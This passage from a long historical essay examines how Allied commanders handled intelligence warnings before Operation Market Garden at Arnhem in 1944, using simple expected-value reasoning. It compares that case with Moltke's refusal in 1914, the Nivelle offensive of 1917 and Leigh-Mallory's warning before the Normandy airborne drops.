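Market was therefore a response to the warnings about II SS Panzer Corps, which popular accounts of the battle often leave out. Under Comet, one brigade would have gone to Arnhem. Market raised this to four, with the whole 1st Airborne Division going first and the Polish brigade following, while the American 101st and 82nd Airborne Divisions took the bridges around Eindhoven, Grave and Nijmegen.

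Adding troops to Comet does not quite fit the definition of escalation of commitment, because the operation had not begun and so could not be failing. The reports concerned enemy strength, and sending more troops was a sensible response. But Dempsey concluded from the same reports that the army should cross the Rhine somewhere else.

The rule for deciding whether to continue shows how both could be partly right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that after the decrypts Comet had a 30 per cent chance of success, success was worth 100, failure would lose 20 and continuing would use further resources worth 5. Comet would be worth 30 − 14 − 5 = 11. Market put three divisions at risk, so suppose its failure would lose 50 and it would use resources worth 10. If the extra troops raised the chance of success to 50 per cent, Market would be worth 50 − 25 − 10 = 15. Enlarging the plan would be better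 than leaving it alone if it raised the chance of success above about 47 per cent. But if a crossing at Wesel was worth 20, Montgomery should have moved the operation instead of enlarging it.

The larger plan also depended on more things going right. The aircraft could not carry the 1st Airborne Division and the Poles in one journey, so they were to arrive over three days, each of which needed good weather over England. Some of the first troops would have to stay behind to guard the landing grounds for the later ones. Market also lost an element of surprise because it had no *coup de main*, in which gliders would land troops right at the bridges. Pen & Sword's *Proposed Airborne Assaults in the Liberation of Europe*, a publisher's summary of a book on the cancelled operations, notes that Comet included one, and the division's papers of 6 September include a flight table for such a party.

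Max Hastings, reviewing a history of the battle in The New York Review of Books, blames air commanders who feared the German anti-aircraft guns around the bridges. Ritchie emphasises the ground south of the Arnhem bridge, which was polder, low farmland reclaimed from water and cut into small fields by ditches up to 12 feet wide. He thinks no responsible commander could have authorised a substantial glider landing there. His argument is persuasive against a mass landing, but it doesn't rule out landing a few gliders. The planners themselves chose a drop zone about a mile south of the bridge for the Polish parachutists to use on the third day.

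If fear of flak determined the choice of landing zones, the planners reduced one danger they had been warned about by increasing another. Landing far from the guns meant a long march to the bridge, which would be most dangerous if there were good German troops in Arnhem.

### Worse reports and better estimates

Between 11 and 13 September, the Allies received Dutch reports that parts of the 9th SS Panzer Division had arrived at Arnhem. The reports named a barracks that panzer troops had moved into and mentioned a collection point for the division's men. A separate document suggested that both SS divisions were in the area, probably refitting from a depot at Cleve, just across the German border. Williams's staff thought the information possible but uncertain.

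On 12 September Lieutenant Colonel Anthony Tasker, the intelligence chief of the First Allied Airborne Army, flew to Belgium. His headquarters was in England and relied on Montgomery's staff for most of its information about the enemy. At Second Army he found officers strongly inclined to play down reports of German activity at Arnhem, though they had been worried a few days earlier. They told him that many of the units once thought to be there had moved up to the front. He reported that there was no direct evidence of much beyond the flak defences around Arnhem and Nijmegen.

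The airborne troops' own estimates changed after his visit. A summary that circulated in the 1st Airborne Division on 13 September warned of about 10,000 troops north of Arnhem, possibly one or two battered panzer divisions. The next day's summary took a "more optimistic" view. The reasoning was that the Germans were so short of men that everyone who could carry a weapon must be fighting further south, so the barracks at Arnhem were unlikely to hold fighting troops. Also on 14 September, a Dutch report to MI6, the British secret service, identified the 9th SS Panzer Division at particular places just north-east of the town.

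The argument about German manpower had some merit, and some units did go south. But the staff was using an inference from the general state of the German army to counter reports of what people in Arnhem could see. The Allies also had strong evidence that the argument was wrong. From 5 September their aircraft photographed the German 15th Army escaping by ferry and barge across the Scheldt estuary, west of Antwerp. In 16 days the Germans brought out about 100,000 men, and at least three of the six divisions they saved later fought against Market Garden. British intelligence officers admitted that Allied forces might meet some of these troops, but the plan did not change.

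The British had good reason to be wary of Dutch sources. German counter-intelligence had run a long deception in the Netherlands, and *Intelligence*, a web page about the battle on Pegasus Archive, reports that Britain had lost fifty agents to betrayals. According to Klinkert (2019), in *Operation Market Garden*, the British still feared that the Germans had penetrated the resistance. But the Dutch reports matched what the decrypted order had led the Allies to expect, and a German deception would have been unlikely to reveal a real move that the Germans had ordered in cipher. The reports were therefore some evidence that the Germans had carried out the order.

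At Eisenhower's headquarters, Major General Kenneth Strong, the head of intelligence, took the reports seriously. Eisenhower's chief of staff, Lieutenant General Walter Bedell Smith, raised the matter with Montgomery in person. He suggested putting a second airborne division at Arnhem, if necessary by taking it from the American landings further south. Bedell Smith later said that Montgomery "ridiculed the idea".

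This was a much smaller change than cancelling the operation. It would have kept Arnhem as the objective and moved troops already in the plan, though it would have left fewer Americans to seize the bridges on the way. But Montgomery does not seem to have argued about where the troops would be most useful. According to Ritchie, Montgomery had already strengthened the plan once and would not accept that it needed strengthening again. His response to the first warning may have made him more willing to dismiss the next.

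Historians disagree about who else tried to warn Montgomery. Klinkert counts Williams among the officers who urged him not to underestimate the Germans, along with his chief of staff, Major General Freddie de Guingand, who telephoned from England. Ritchie's documents show Williams underestimating them himself. On 18 September, after the Allies had met II SS Panzer Corps in battle, Williams's staff still wrote that the 9th Division could not be very formidable. He later told another historian that the corps had been stronger than he expected. The wartime paper is better evidence than a secondhand account of a private warning, although Williams may have been more cautious in conversation.

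The warning also received less attention as it passed down the chain of command. Pegasus Archive faults Lieutenant General Frederick Browning, who commanded the British airborne corps, for making no effort to warn the 1st Airborne Division that it might meet strong armour. Ritchie found otherwise. Brigadier Gerald Lathbury, whose brigade was to capture the Arnhem bridge, wrote in 1954 that Browning had mentioned the panzer corps at the first briefing for Comet. Nobody mentioned it in later briefings, and Lathbury wrote, "I certainly never considered it in my plan." The staffs kept Comet's objective when they replaced it with Market, but they seem to have dropped the warning that had led them to enlarge the operation.

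### The photographs of tanks

The best-known warning came from Major Brian Urquhart, the intelligence chief of Browning's corps, who was not related to Major General Roy Urquhart, the commander of the 1st Airborne Division. In 1967 he told researchers for the journalist Cornelius Ryan that he had received low-level photographs of German tanks near Arnhem shortly before the landings. He showed them to Browning, who seemed uninterested and wondered whether the tanks worked. Soon afterwards Urquhart was sent on leave, ostensibly for medical reasons. Ryan's book *A Bridge Too Far* (1974) and its film adaptation made the story famous.

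Urquhart gave himself a larger part in his 1987 memoirs. He wrote that a report about the SS corps alarmed him after the Allies had approved Market Garden, and that he asked a Spitfire squadron at RAF Benson to take low-level photographs to convince Browning. Ritchie shows that this order of events is wrong. Reports about the corps had circulated during the planning for Comet, and Browning himself had passed them on.

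Ritchie also doubts that anyone flew such a mission. The Benson squadron's Spitfires had low-level cameras that pointed forwards and covered a small area, so the pilot had to fly straight at a target whose position he already knew. The cameras were no use for searching a forest for tanks. A committee had to approve each request for the strategic squadrons, and Ritchie thinks it would have refused this one. The squadron's records list the low-level flights that photographed the bridges on 6 September, but no flight like the one Urquhart described.

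Yet there were photographs of tanks, and one turned up in 2014 in the RAF collection at Wageningen University in the Netherlands. A Spitfire from Benson took it from high altitude on 12 September 1944. It shows a column of armoured vehicles on a track in the Deelerwoud, a wood a few miles north of Arnhem, with what were probably fuel dumps nearby. Anthony Hibbert, a brigade major in the 1st Airborne Division, separately remembered Urquhart showing him pictures of tanks under trees at about that time. Ritchie concludes that Urquhart saw enlargements of this high-altitude photography and later took them for low-level photographs.

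He then argues that the tanks were not from II SS Panzer Corps. They included Panzer IIIs and early Panzer IVs with short guns. The German army no longer used Panzer IIIs in the front line, and there is no record of such early models in the battle at Arnhem. A training regiment of the Luftwaffe's Hermann Goering Division had old tanks of both types and had often used the area for exercises. On 11 September the Germans ordered all its remaining units south to Eindhoven. A second aircraft photographed the wood late on 12 September, when the parking place was empty. On 17 September American paratroopers met the same mixture of old tanks near Son, north of Eindhoven, where Allied aircraft soon knocked out several of them.

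The evidence that the regiment owned these tanks is circumstantial. Ritchie could not find the interpreters' report on the photographs, and the surviving records show only that the first report on the flight mentioned Deelen, the airfield beside the wood. The regiment's complete list of tanks for September is also missing. Still, the type of tank, the date of the order, the empty parking place and the encounter at Son are all consistent with this. Anyone who argues that the SS corps owned the tanks must explain why nobody met them at Arnhem.

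A photo interpreter in 1944 could not have known all this, but he could have noticed that the tanks were obsolete and had no branches over them, although front-line crews usually camouflaged their vehicles against air attack. He could also have known that the Germans trained tank crews nearby. Old tanks were nearly as likely to appear in a training area whether or not the SS corps was at Arnhem, so the photographs should have changed the estimate very little. Browning's question about whether the tanks worked now looks fair, whatever his reasons for asking it.

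The photographs have become the symbol of ignored intelligence, but Hastings calls them redundant because the decrypts had already shown "indisputably" that the SS divisions were close. He is right that the case against the planners does not depend on Urquhart, but "indisputably" is too strong. The decrypts showed an order to move and the position of a headquarters, but not how well the refitted troops would fight, and no later decrypt repeated that the corps was at Arnhem. Still, the decrypts alone had been enough to make Dempsey want a different plan, and together with the Dutch reports they were enough to justify another look at the existing one.

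### What the troops met

The first parachutes opened over the British drop zones at 1.40 p.m. on 17 September, and Lieutenant Colonel John Frost's battalion reached the north end of the Arnhem bridge at about eight that evening. By then SS reinforcements had driven south across it towards Nijmegen. German troops blocked most of the division from joining Frost, whose men held their end of the bridge until the third day of their stand. The ground forces, advancing up a single road, did not take the Nijmegen bridge until 20 September and never reached Frost. On the night of 25 September boats brought about 2,500 survivors of the airborne force back across the Rhine. About 1,500 British paratroopers had died, and the Germans had captured 6,000.

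According to Ritchie, there were hardly any German tanks around Arnhem on 17 September, although the usual explanation for years was that the 1st Airborne Division had landed on top of two crack panzer divisions. The tanks that eventually confronted the British came mostly from Germany or other fronts. The division had expected some armour and brought anti-tank guns, but it did not expect the Germans to put together a defence so quickly. Within 24 hours they had mobilised trainees, convalescents, sailors, airmen and garrison troops, in units that the commanders of the home defence districts had prepared for this purpose. The remains of the 9th SS Panzer Division gave this force an experienced core. Before the Normandy landings, the SS corps had also trained intensively to fight airborne troops.

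The warnings were right about where the corps was, but the argument over them was mostly about tanks. Williams could correctly say that the SS divisions had few tanks and wrongly conclude that they were not dangerous. Montgomery admitted the mistake in his memoirs, writing that the Allies had known about the corps but were "wrong in supposing that it could not fight effectively".

The Allies had reasons to expect a quick German response. Ritchie thinks that intelligence could not have predicted its speed, but that is true only of the exact speed. Klinkert reports that Ultra messages from 9 to 14 September showed the Germans taking the possibility of airborne landings around Nijmegen and Arnhem seriously. Williams told Hastings in 1982 that the Germans "always punished mistakes", as the Allies had learned in the Mediterranean and in Normandy. A staff that remembered this would have worried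 about a plan in which the troops needed hours to reach their most important bridge.

### A week-old plan with powerful backing

Market Garden's momentum did not come from long preparation. The British had prepared for months before the Somme, but the Market Garden landings came only a week after the decision to replace Comet and barely two weeks after Montgomery's first order to cross at Arnhem. Some of the paperwork was still Comet's or had no proper name. In a copy of the outline plan in Ryan's archive, somebody has crossed out the typed codename "Sixteen" and written "Market" by hand. "Fifteen" had been the working title of Comet, and *Cancelled Airborne Operations* infers that Market was the sixteenth operation the division had planned since D-Day.

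The airborne forces had spent the summer preparing for operations that never took place. TracesOfWar's *Operation Beneficiary* describes a plan to help capture St Malo that fell through because the planners could not agree on the use of the navy. Operation Hands Up would have put troops 60 miles ahead of the American Third Army in Brittany, but the Third Army's advance made it unnecessary. Linnet, planned for early September, would have blocked the German retreat near Tournai, in Belgium, but the Guards Armoured Division got there first.

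The Allies seem to have found it easy to cancel airborne operations, but usually because ground troops had already reached the objective. Cancelling Linnet did not require anyone to admit that the Germans were stronger than expected. The Allies cancelled Comet partly because of enemy strength, but within hours they replaced it with a larger version of the same idea.

The cancellations also made some people eager for the next operation to go ahead. General George Marshall, the head of the US Army, wanted the Allies to use airborne troops strategically, and Eisenhower had been looking for a chance to do so. The First Allied Airborne Army was idle in England while the war seemed close to ending. Hastings describes Browning, who had seen no action since the First World War, as desperate to lead his corps before Germany surrendered. When Major General Richard Gale, who had commanded the 6th Airborne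 Division in Normandy, told Browning that he would have resigned rather than carry out the plan, Browning asked him to keep his doubts to himself for the sake of morale.

Pegasus Archive rejects the idea that ambition made Browning reckless. On 4 September he had threatened to resign over a hurried second version of Linnet, for which his men would not have had proper maps or briefings. The threat is good evidence that he could refuse an order, but not that he was equally willing to a week later, after yet another cancellation. It also makes his silence about Market more puzzling. Hastings may be too hard on him personally. But having an unused army was a poor reason to fight a particular battle, because if Germany really was about to collapse, the Allies could win without fighting it.

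Belief in that collapse was widespread. Intelligence staff at Eisenhower's headquarters wrote in late August that the German army in the west "has had it". Second Army then advanced 250 miles in six days. According to *Antwerp, Arnhem and Some Controversies*, a chapter of the Canadian official history, the Allies in this period worried more about supplies than about the Germans. *Market Garden*, a government booklet for the battle's anniversary, describes the operation as meant to open the way to the Ruhr and end the war in a few months. By the second week of September the intelligence services could see that German resistance was stiffening, but an estimate that had been right in August still shaped the plan.

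Montgomery also had a reason of his own to hurry. Eisenhower had placed the airborne army at his disposal, and after the Brussels meeting he got extra supplies by air and by American trucks, an arrangement that immobilised some American divisions. Other commanders wanted those supplies back. Hastings thinks the main purpose of the operation was to force Eisenhower to support a northern drive into Germany, which he would have to do once the British were across the Rhine. Ritchie likewise says that Montgomery was determined to beat the Americans into Germany. If he had called off the attack, he might have lost his priority over General George Patton's army to the south. That was a much stronger reason not to stop for Montgomery than for the Allies as a whole.

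The V-2 added another reason for choosing Arnhem, although Montgomery had first chosen it four days before the first rocket fell. The rockets mattered on 9 and 10 September, when Dempsey proposed Wesel. A crossing there might have surrounded the Ruhr just as well, but it would have done less to cut off the rockets in the western Netherlands. According to American Heritage, the operation seemed to solve three problems at once, by keeping the pursuit going, getting past the German frontier defences and crossing the Rhine. Its backers did not all want the same thing from it, and anyone who proposed another target had to satisfy them all.

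### Why the Allies kept to Arnhem

The Allies had spent very little on Market by the time the warnings came in, so sunk-cost bias is hard to find in the decision to launch it. The airborne forces were not a sunk cost either, since the men and aircraft could still be used elsewhere. Leaving them unused might still have looked like a waste of the money and training that had gone into them, but the pressure to use them also came from hopes for what they might do.

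The bias could also have appeared during the battle. Hastings accuses Browning of committing more to the operation long after it had failed, but the record is mixed. On 20 September the commander of the 52nd Division offered to send a brigade to Arnhem by glider. Browning, who was out of touch with the trapped division, replied that the situation was better than the commander thought. By 24 September Browning was inclined to accept, but Montgomery and Dempsey overruled him, apparently because they did not want to lose another infantry formation. The evacuation came the following night. Their refusal to send more men after heavy losses was the opposite of escalation. Some of the fighting after 20 September was also meant to get the survivors out, which was a reason to continue regardless of past losses.

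Before the landings, structural lock-in was weak too. The Allies had cancelled Comet only hours before take-off, if Otway's time is right, and no agreement with another army tied Montgomery to 17 September. He also had an alternative objective, which he had named himself on 3 September. After the landings, a lightly armed division north of the Rhine could not simply withdraw, and the ground forces had to keep attacking up the one road that led to it. The last good moment to stop was therefore the evening of 16 September.

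The short timetable caused a milder kind of lock-in. Pegasus Archive argues that nobody could have altered the basic plan so close to the landings, but that a proper warning would still have helped. Lathbury's brigade could have carried more anti-tank ammunition and kept together on the way to the bridge, instead of sending its three battalions along separate routes. When staffs put a plan together in a week, they have little time to absorb new information, even though they haven't had long enough to become attached to the plan.

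The evidence for discounted warnings is much stronger. Between 10 and 16 September, the reports from Arnhem became more specific while the estimates that reached the airborne troops became more optimistic. Officers at 21st Army Group doubted the reports that the SS divisions had arrived, and said the divisions would be harmless even if they had. Each doubt was reasonable alone, but together they meant that hardly any news from Arnhem could have changed the plan. Montgomery responded to the first warning by tripling the airborne force, but then treated the matter as closed.

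Klinkert concludes that this was a failure of command, not intelligence, because the right information was available. But Williams and his staff also deserve some of the blame, because they received the reports and interpreted them in a way that gave Montgomery grounds for ignoring them. Montgomery himself turned down both Dempsey's proposal and Bedell Smith's.

There is a serious argument that he was still right to go on. The operation offered a chance to cross the Rhine in 1944, and the air and army commanders agreed that a bridgehead there would make it worthwhile. Every week of delay would give the Germans time to recover. An American air force history published by the US Department of Defense says that critics of the timing should consider this need for immediate action. It calls the operation possibly 80 per cent successful because the front moved forward 48 miles and only one difficult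 river crossing remained. Hastings answers that without the last bridge the Allies held a long corridor that led nowhere. Hastings is more convincing, since the main purpose was to cross the Rhine. But the case for urgency does not depend on the 80 per cent figure, which describes the result.

The case against going to Arnhem depends more on what else the Allies could have done than on the panzer reports. They could have opened the port of Antwerp first, and the value of doing so was visible at the time. Montgomery had captured the docks intact on 4 September, but the port was useless while the Germans held the banks of the Scheldt between it and the sea, as Admiral Sir Bertram Ramsay had warned him. On 9 September Eisenhower told the Combined Chiefs of Staff, the top Anglo-American military committee, that he needed deep-water ports before any further large advance. Bedell Smith also thought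 that opening a port came next. Clearing the Scheldt early might also have trapped the 15th Army. The first Allied ship did not unload at Antwerp until 28 November.

Antony Beevor goes further in his 2018 history, the book Hastings was reviewing. *The Battle of Arnhem* (Leslie C., 2019), a CIA officer's review in the agency's journal, quotes his verdict that it was "a very bad plan right from the start and right from the top". Beevor's evidence includes the fact that tanks could not leave the road from Nijmegen to Arnhem, which ran along an embankment across wet fields. Prince Bernhard, the Dutch commander-in-chief, warned Montgomery about this ground. Dutch staff officers knew the route from their own examinations, in which any candidate who advanced straight up the main road failed, but the British planners did not consult them.

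If Beevor is right, the warnings about the SS divisions matter less than they seem to, because the plan would have been a mistake even with Arnhem almost empty. The error would then have been choosing the plan at the beginning of September rather than sticking to it. Pegasus Archive disagrees, holding that without the two SS divisions the airborne troops would have reached Arnhem easily and held it for a long time. Nobody can settle this, but the two views disagree less about the warnings than they appear to. Everything else about the plan was so difficult that it needed the enemy to be absent, which made a report of his presence especially strong evidence against it. On the bad ground that Beevor describes, even a weakened corps could do great damage.

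Montgomery's defenders have the most trouble explaining why he rejected Bedell Smith's proposal to strengthen the landing at Arnhem. He could have rejected the move to Wesel because of the V-2s, and attacked before opening Antwerp because he thought the Rhine could not wait. Neither reason affected how many divisions he should put at Arnhem. When Bedell Smith came to see him, the only new information was that two SS panzer divisions were probably there.

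## Other military plans: changed, abandoned or proved right

### Why disasters make a biased sample

Historians have studied the warnings before the Somme and Arnhem closely because both operations went badly. Few people look for the pessimistic reports that preceded a success, and plans that commanders dropped in good time usually leave little to write about beyond cancelled orders. Famous disasters therefore cannot show how often warnings are right, or how often commanders ignore them.

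Studying only failed operations can make warnings look more useful than they are. Suppose an army carries out 100 operations and 30 of them fail. Serious warnings came in before 27 of the 30 failures, and also before 56 of the 70 successes. A historian who studies only the failures will find that the commander had been warned in 90 per cent of cases, and may conclude that commanders should listen to warnings. But only 27 of the 83 operations with warnings failed, so a warning should raise a commander's estimate of the chance of failure only from 30 to about 33 per cent. Such a warning is about 1.1 times as likely before a failure as before a success. In the worked example of a commander with a good alternative, a report had to be about 1.8 times as likely before a failure as before a success to justify stopping.

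The sample also exaggerates how often commanders ignore bad news. If the same army planned another 40 operations and cancelled them after bad news, none would appear among its battles.

Knowing the result causes a second problem, hindsight bias, which is the tendency to think after an event that it was more predictable than it was. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. He told some of them how it had ended, but he gave different groups different endings, most of which were false. When asked how likely each ending had been, people tended to give a higher probability to the one they had been told. The CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen*, an article about the psychology of intelligence work, says that people who judge analysts after a failure overrate how well they would have done themselves.

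The tank photographs from Arnhem, which were weak evidence at the time, owe much of their fame to hindsight.

### Betts on warnings

The political scientist Richard Betts made the best-known case against expecting too much of warnings in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978). He argued that reorganising the intelligence services cannot prevent failures, because the evidence is ambiguous and leaders often dismiss correct estimates. He attributed the major failures mainly to the psychology of leaders, and much less to analysts missing the relevant facts.

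If evidence is always ambiguous, commanders will receive worrying reports, such as news of a fresh enemy division or bad ground, before almost every operation, including the ones that succeed. If an operation fails, the report that warned of trouble will look like the one that mattered. A commander who stopped whenever he received such a report would almost never attack.

A joke in Betts's footnotes concerns a retired British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950. He supposedly said that worriers came to him every year predicting war, that he denied it each time, and that he was wrong only twice. He was right in almost every year, but his record was useless because the two mistakes were the world wars. How often warnings are wrong matters less than how the harm from acting on a false one compares with the harm from ignoring a true one.

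False alarms also weaken later warnings. Betts reports that the Israeli command thought an Arab attack more likely in May 1973 than that October. No attack came in May, and David Elazar, the chief of staff, lost credibility with his colleagues because he had been wrong. He could not persuade them in October, when he was right. Correct warnings can also look false. Betts quotes Avi Shlaim's point that if the enemy cancels a predicted attack because he has lost surprise, the prediction appears to have failed.

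Betts's points about ambiguous evidence and leaders' psychology are in tension. If the evidence is ambiguous, a leader who dismisses a correct estimate may have behaved reasonably, and the outcome alone doesn't show that his psychology was at fault. Showing that requires knowing what he thought of the report and why, which is easier to establish in some cases than in others.

### The German deployment of August 1914

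On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered the German army to mobilise. The army's war plan, which followed the Schlieffen Plan, assumed a war with both France and Russia and sent most of the army west. Soon afterwards, a telegram arrived from Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London. He reported that Britain might guarantee French neutrality if Germany did not attack France. The Kaiser told Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, to send the army east instead.

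Moltke refused to send the army east. According to HistoryNet, he said it would be "a disorganized mob of armed men with no arrangements for supply". He added that the arrangements for the west had taken a year and nobody could alter them now. The Kaiser replied that Moltke's uncle, who had commanded the Prussian army when it defeated France in 1870, would have given him a different answer.

In Moltke's account, the two men then reached a compromise. The army would finish deploying in the west, and Moltke would then move as many troops east as the Kaiser wanted. But the Kaiser also halted the first step of the western plan, the entry into Luxembourg, which upset Moltke badly. Late that evening a message from London made clear that there was no such offer. Weapons and Warfare calls the supposed offer a wishful misinterpretation by Lichnowsky. The Kaiser then told Moltke to go ahead.

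After the war, Wilhelm Groener, who ran the General Staff's railway section in 1914, disputed what Moltke had said. So did Hermann von Staab, another railway officer, who published a book of charts in 1925 to prove that the trains could have moved four armies to the east. According to Chicago Boyz (2018), a blog that retells the scene, Staab took Moltke's answer as an insult to the railway bureau.

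Staab and Groener knew the railways better than Moltke did, but neither was a neutral witness. Staab was defending his department. Groener belonged to a group of retired officers who, according to Zuber's *Inventing the Schlieffen Plan*, held that Moltke's predecessor had left a nearly infallible plan and that Moltke had failed to understand it. An officer who believed this had a motive to make Moltke look incompetent. The charts also addressed only part of Moltke's objection. Even if the trains had arrived on time, the troops would have needed food, ammunition and orders for a campaign that nobody had prepared in detail.

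The General Staff had no current plan for deploying in the east because it had stopped updating its eastern plan in 1913, when it expected France to join any war between Germany and Russia. HistoryNet criticises Moltke for not telling the Kaiser that an eastern plan had been drawn up. But that plan was out of date and had no current timetable, so using it would have meant several days of confusion.

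This is an unusually clear case of structural lock-in, because Moltke would have refused whether or not Lichnowsky's report was true. The decision that mattered was the one in 1913 to go without an eastern plan. It was reasonable to expect France to fight, since it was Russia's ally, but an eastern plan would have taken only some staff officers' time. Without one, the Kaiser could not respond to a diplomatic change even if it was real.

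Germany would have been worse off if Moltke had obeyed. France ordered mobilisation the same afternoon, and a German army on trains to East Prussia would have left France facing a nearly open frontier. Moltke's inflexibility protected Germany because the report was false, but he would have been just as inflexible if it had been true.

### The Nivelle offensive, April 1917

General Robert Nivelle became French commander-in-chief at the end of 1916. His successful counter-attacks at Verdun had given him immense prestige, according to 1914-1918-online's *Nivelle, Robert Georges* (2015). He promised to break through on the Western Front within 48 hours. The French would attack mainly along the Chemin des Dames, a ridge above the river Aisne, while the British attacked further north at Arras.

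Several of the plan's assumptions failed before the offensive began. At the end of February the Germans started withdrawing to the shorter, stronger Hindenburg Line, giving up much of the bulge in the front that the Allies had planned to attack from two sides. According to Aspects of History's *The Catastrophe of the Nivelle Offensive*, the French now had to assault much stronger positions, about which they had poor intelligence.

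The Germans also learned the plan through a series of leaks, which Readly's *Nivelle offensive* (2024) describes. Early in the year they captured papers that General Erich Ludendorff, who directed the German war effort, called a "capital piece of information". In a March raid they found Nivelle's instructions on the purpose and conditions of the offensive, which revealed its scale. Nivelle went on circulating plans widely, and the Germans then captured a sergeant carrying a document that detailed the movements of particular units. By then Nivelle had also told politicians and journalists about the offensive to win their support, and every waiter in Paris was said to know about it.

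Chemins de mémoire's *Robert, Georges Nivelle*, a page on a French government site, names General Philippe Pétain and Hubert Lyautey, briefly the war minister, among those who doubted the plan at the time. Lyautey's successor, Paul Painlevé, was also worried. On 6 April the political leaders met Nivelle and his senior generals at Compiègne. Pétain and others expressed their doubts, and Nivelle offered to resign, but the politicians refused. He assured them that he would not fight another Somme and would stop the attack if it had not broken through in about 48 hours.

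This was a stop rule, a condition stated in advance under which a commander will abandon the plan. The attack began on 16 April and did not break through, but Nivelle was still attacking two days later. He suspended the offensive on 21 April, according to Chemins de mémoire, but then resumed it, and the fighting lasted into May. The government dismissed him on 15 May and gave his post to Pétain. Painlevé told the French parliament that 34,000 men had died in ten days, according to a 1919 report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive. Estimates of the total losses vary widely, and Chemins de mémoire's figure of 350,000 men is at the high end.

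The obvious weakness of the promise was that Nivelle himself judged whether he had kept it. The French had taken ground and prisoners, so he could call the result a partial success and pursue smaller objectives on the ridge. The British were also still fighting at Arras, partly to help him, and it would have been awkward to stop while they went on. But he had made the promise to rule out this kind of argument, and had himself said that a slow battle for ground was not worth fighting.

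The warnings that surprise had been lost were also unusually strong. A frightened general might have predicted disaster before any offensive, but an enemy who has captured an order is much more likely to be ready than not. Nivelle discounted this kind of evidence. His public boasts had won him support, but they also tied his reputation to the attack, which made the evidence harder to act on.

It is harder to know what Nivelle's subordinates had thought. A commission under General Joseph Brugère investigated the failure, and Weapons and Warfare reports that three of Nivelle's senior generals, Alfred Micheler, Charles Mangin and Olivier Mazel, told the commission they had doubted the plan. They had an incentive to remember having doubts, and Mangin and Mazel had lost their commands, as Nivelle had. The evidence is strongest for Micheler, who had expressed his doubts before the attack.

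1914-1918-online argues that Nivelle got too much of the blame. The government wanted the offensive, Joffre had started preparing it, and the generals intrigued against each other. The commission reached no agreed verdict but clearly implicated the politicians. The argument is fair about the decision to attack, since the politicians had heard the objections at Compiègne and could have stopped him. It is a weaker excuse for what he did after 18 April, when he could see the result.

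### When repeated failure is not a reason to stop

A general argument for persisting after failure might seem to help Nivelle's case. Friedman (2013), in *Cumulative Dynamics and Strategic Assessment*, a Harvard doctoral thesis, points out that most theories of wartime learning treat war like a slot machine. Each attempt has the same unknown chance of success, so every failure is a reason to think that chance is low. But many wars are cumulative. The enemy gives way after some amount of damage that the attacker does not know, so each attack that fails to break him still brings the end closer.

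Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that an enemy will break after somewhere between one and ten attacks, with each number equally likely, and a 20 per cent chance that he will never break. Victory is worth 100 and each attack subtracts 10. A general who is ready to make up to ten attacks gains an expected 80 from victory and makes 6.4 attacks on average, for a net gain of 16. If the first five attacks fail, the chance that the enemy can be beaten falls to two in three. But the general now expects to make only about 3.7 more attacks, so continuing is worth about 30, nearly twice what the plan was worth at the start.

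The five attacks matter because they reduce the number still needed, just as preparation reduces what an offensive still requires, so the argument does not depend on sunk costs. If the general had initially put the chance that the enemy would never break at 50 per cent, even the first attack would not have been worth making, and continuing after five failures would still be worth about −10. The argument therefore depends on the quality of his original estimate, and Friedman discusses at length how decision-makers form such estimates.

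He also gives examples of leaders who despaired too early. Two months before the armistice that ended the Korean War in July 1953, an American planning document approved by President Eisenhower described the search for an acceptable settlement under present conditions as hopeless. In 2007 much of the senior American military leadership opposed sending more troops to Iraq, and by the end of the year violence there had fallen by 90 per cent, at least for a time. Anyone who collected only examples like these would think that leaders give up too soon, though neither case proves that persistence works.

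General Ferdinand Foch defended the cumulative argument at the Brugère Commission in 1917, saying that continuing the Somme offensive might have been more fruitful than Nivelle's plan. Foch's claim was about wearing the Germans down, whereas Nivelle had promised a single sudden blow that would work in two days or not at all. The blow's failure was therefore strong evidence against Nivelle's plan. The politicians had approved the offensive because he said it would not become a battle of attrition, so he needed a new justification to continue it as one.

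### Leigh-Mallory's warning, May 1944

Before the Normandy landings, Allied commanders overruled a warning that turned out to be wrong. Two American airborne divisions, the 82nd and the 101st, were to land by night behind Utah Beach, at the western end of the invasion area. The Germans had flooded the low ground behind the beach, leaving only a few causeways across it. If German troops held the causeways, they could trap the seaborne force on the beach.

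In the last week of May, Allied intelligence found that the German 91st Division had moved into the area where the 82nd was due to land. Little more than a week before the invasion, the planners moved the 82nd's drop zones about ten miles east, to the country around Sainte-Mère-Église, closer to the 101st and to the beach.

Air Chief Marshal Sir Trafford Leigh-Mallory, who commanded the Allied tactical air forces for the invasion, thought the American drops should not take place. He wrote to Eisenhower on 29 May and then went to see him. Eisenhower recalled in his memoirs that Leigh-Mallory expected to lose half the parachutists and 70 per cent of the gliders before they could fight, and that he spoke of the "futile slaughter" of two fine divisions. Eisenhower thought it over alone in his tent. He decided that the Utah landing needed the airborne troops and that the invasion could not easily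 do without Utah, so he told Leigh-Mallory the drops would go ahead.

The losses were far lower than Leigh-Mallory had feared. The Germans brought down about two dozen of more than 800 transport aircraft in the main parachute drops, or roughly 3 per cent. About 2,500 of around 15,500 men in the two divisions, or 16 per cent, were killed, wounded or missing on 6 June, though some of the missing later turned up. According to Eisenhower, Leigh-Mallory quickly admitted that he had been wrong.

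Leigh-Mallory was right that the drop would go badly in some respects. Cloud and anti-aircraft fire scattered the paratroopers over miles of countryside, and many units spent the day looking for each other. But the scattering also confused the Germans, enough men reached the causeways, and the drop was not the massacre he had predicted.

Eisenhower was right to go ahead with the drop, given what he knew then, whatever the result. Leigh-Mallory had estimated the losses, but the decision also depended on what would happen without the drop, and General Omar Bradley, who commanded the American ground forces, had insisted that he could not land at Utah without airborne troops. Leigh-Mallory also had little evidence that the planners had not already used. The German reinforcements were one reason for his alarm, but the planners had already moved the 82nd because of them. Counting the reinforcements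 again would have overstated the danger.

If the Germans had destroyed the two divisions, historians would now quote Leigh-Mallory's letter alongside the reports from Arnhem as one of the most famous ignored warnings of the war. Eisenhower's decision, which he made after an hour alone in his tent, would look stubborn.

The move of the drop zones has had less attention, but it shows that an elaborate plan could change late. The invasion was far larger than Market Garden and had taken much longer to prepare, but the planners could move a division without changing the rest of the timetable. The move also brought the 82nd nearer to the other troops and kept its main purpose, so nobody had to admit that the operation was a mistake. Cancelling the drops, by contrast, would have meant reconsidering the landing on a whole beach.

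### Operation Sea Lion, 1940

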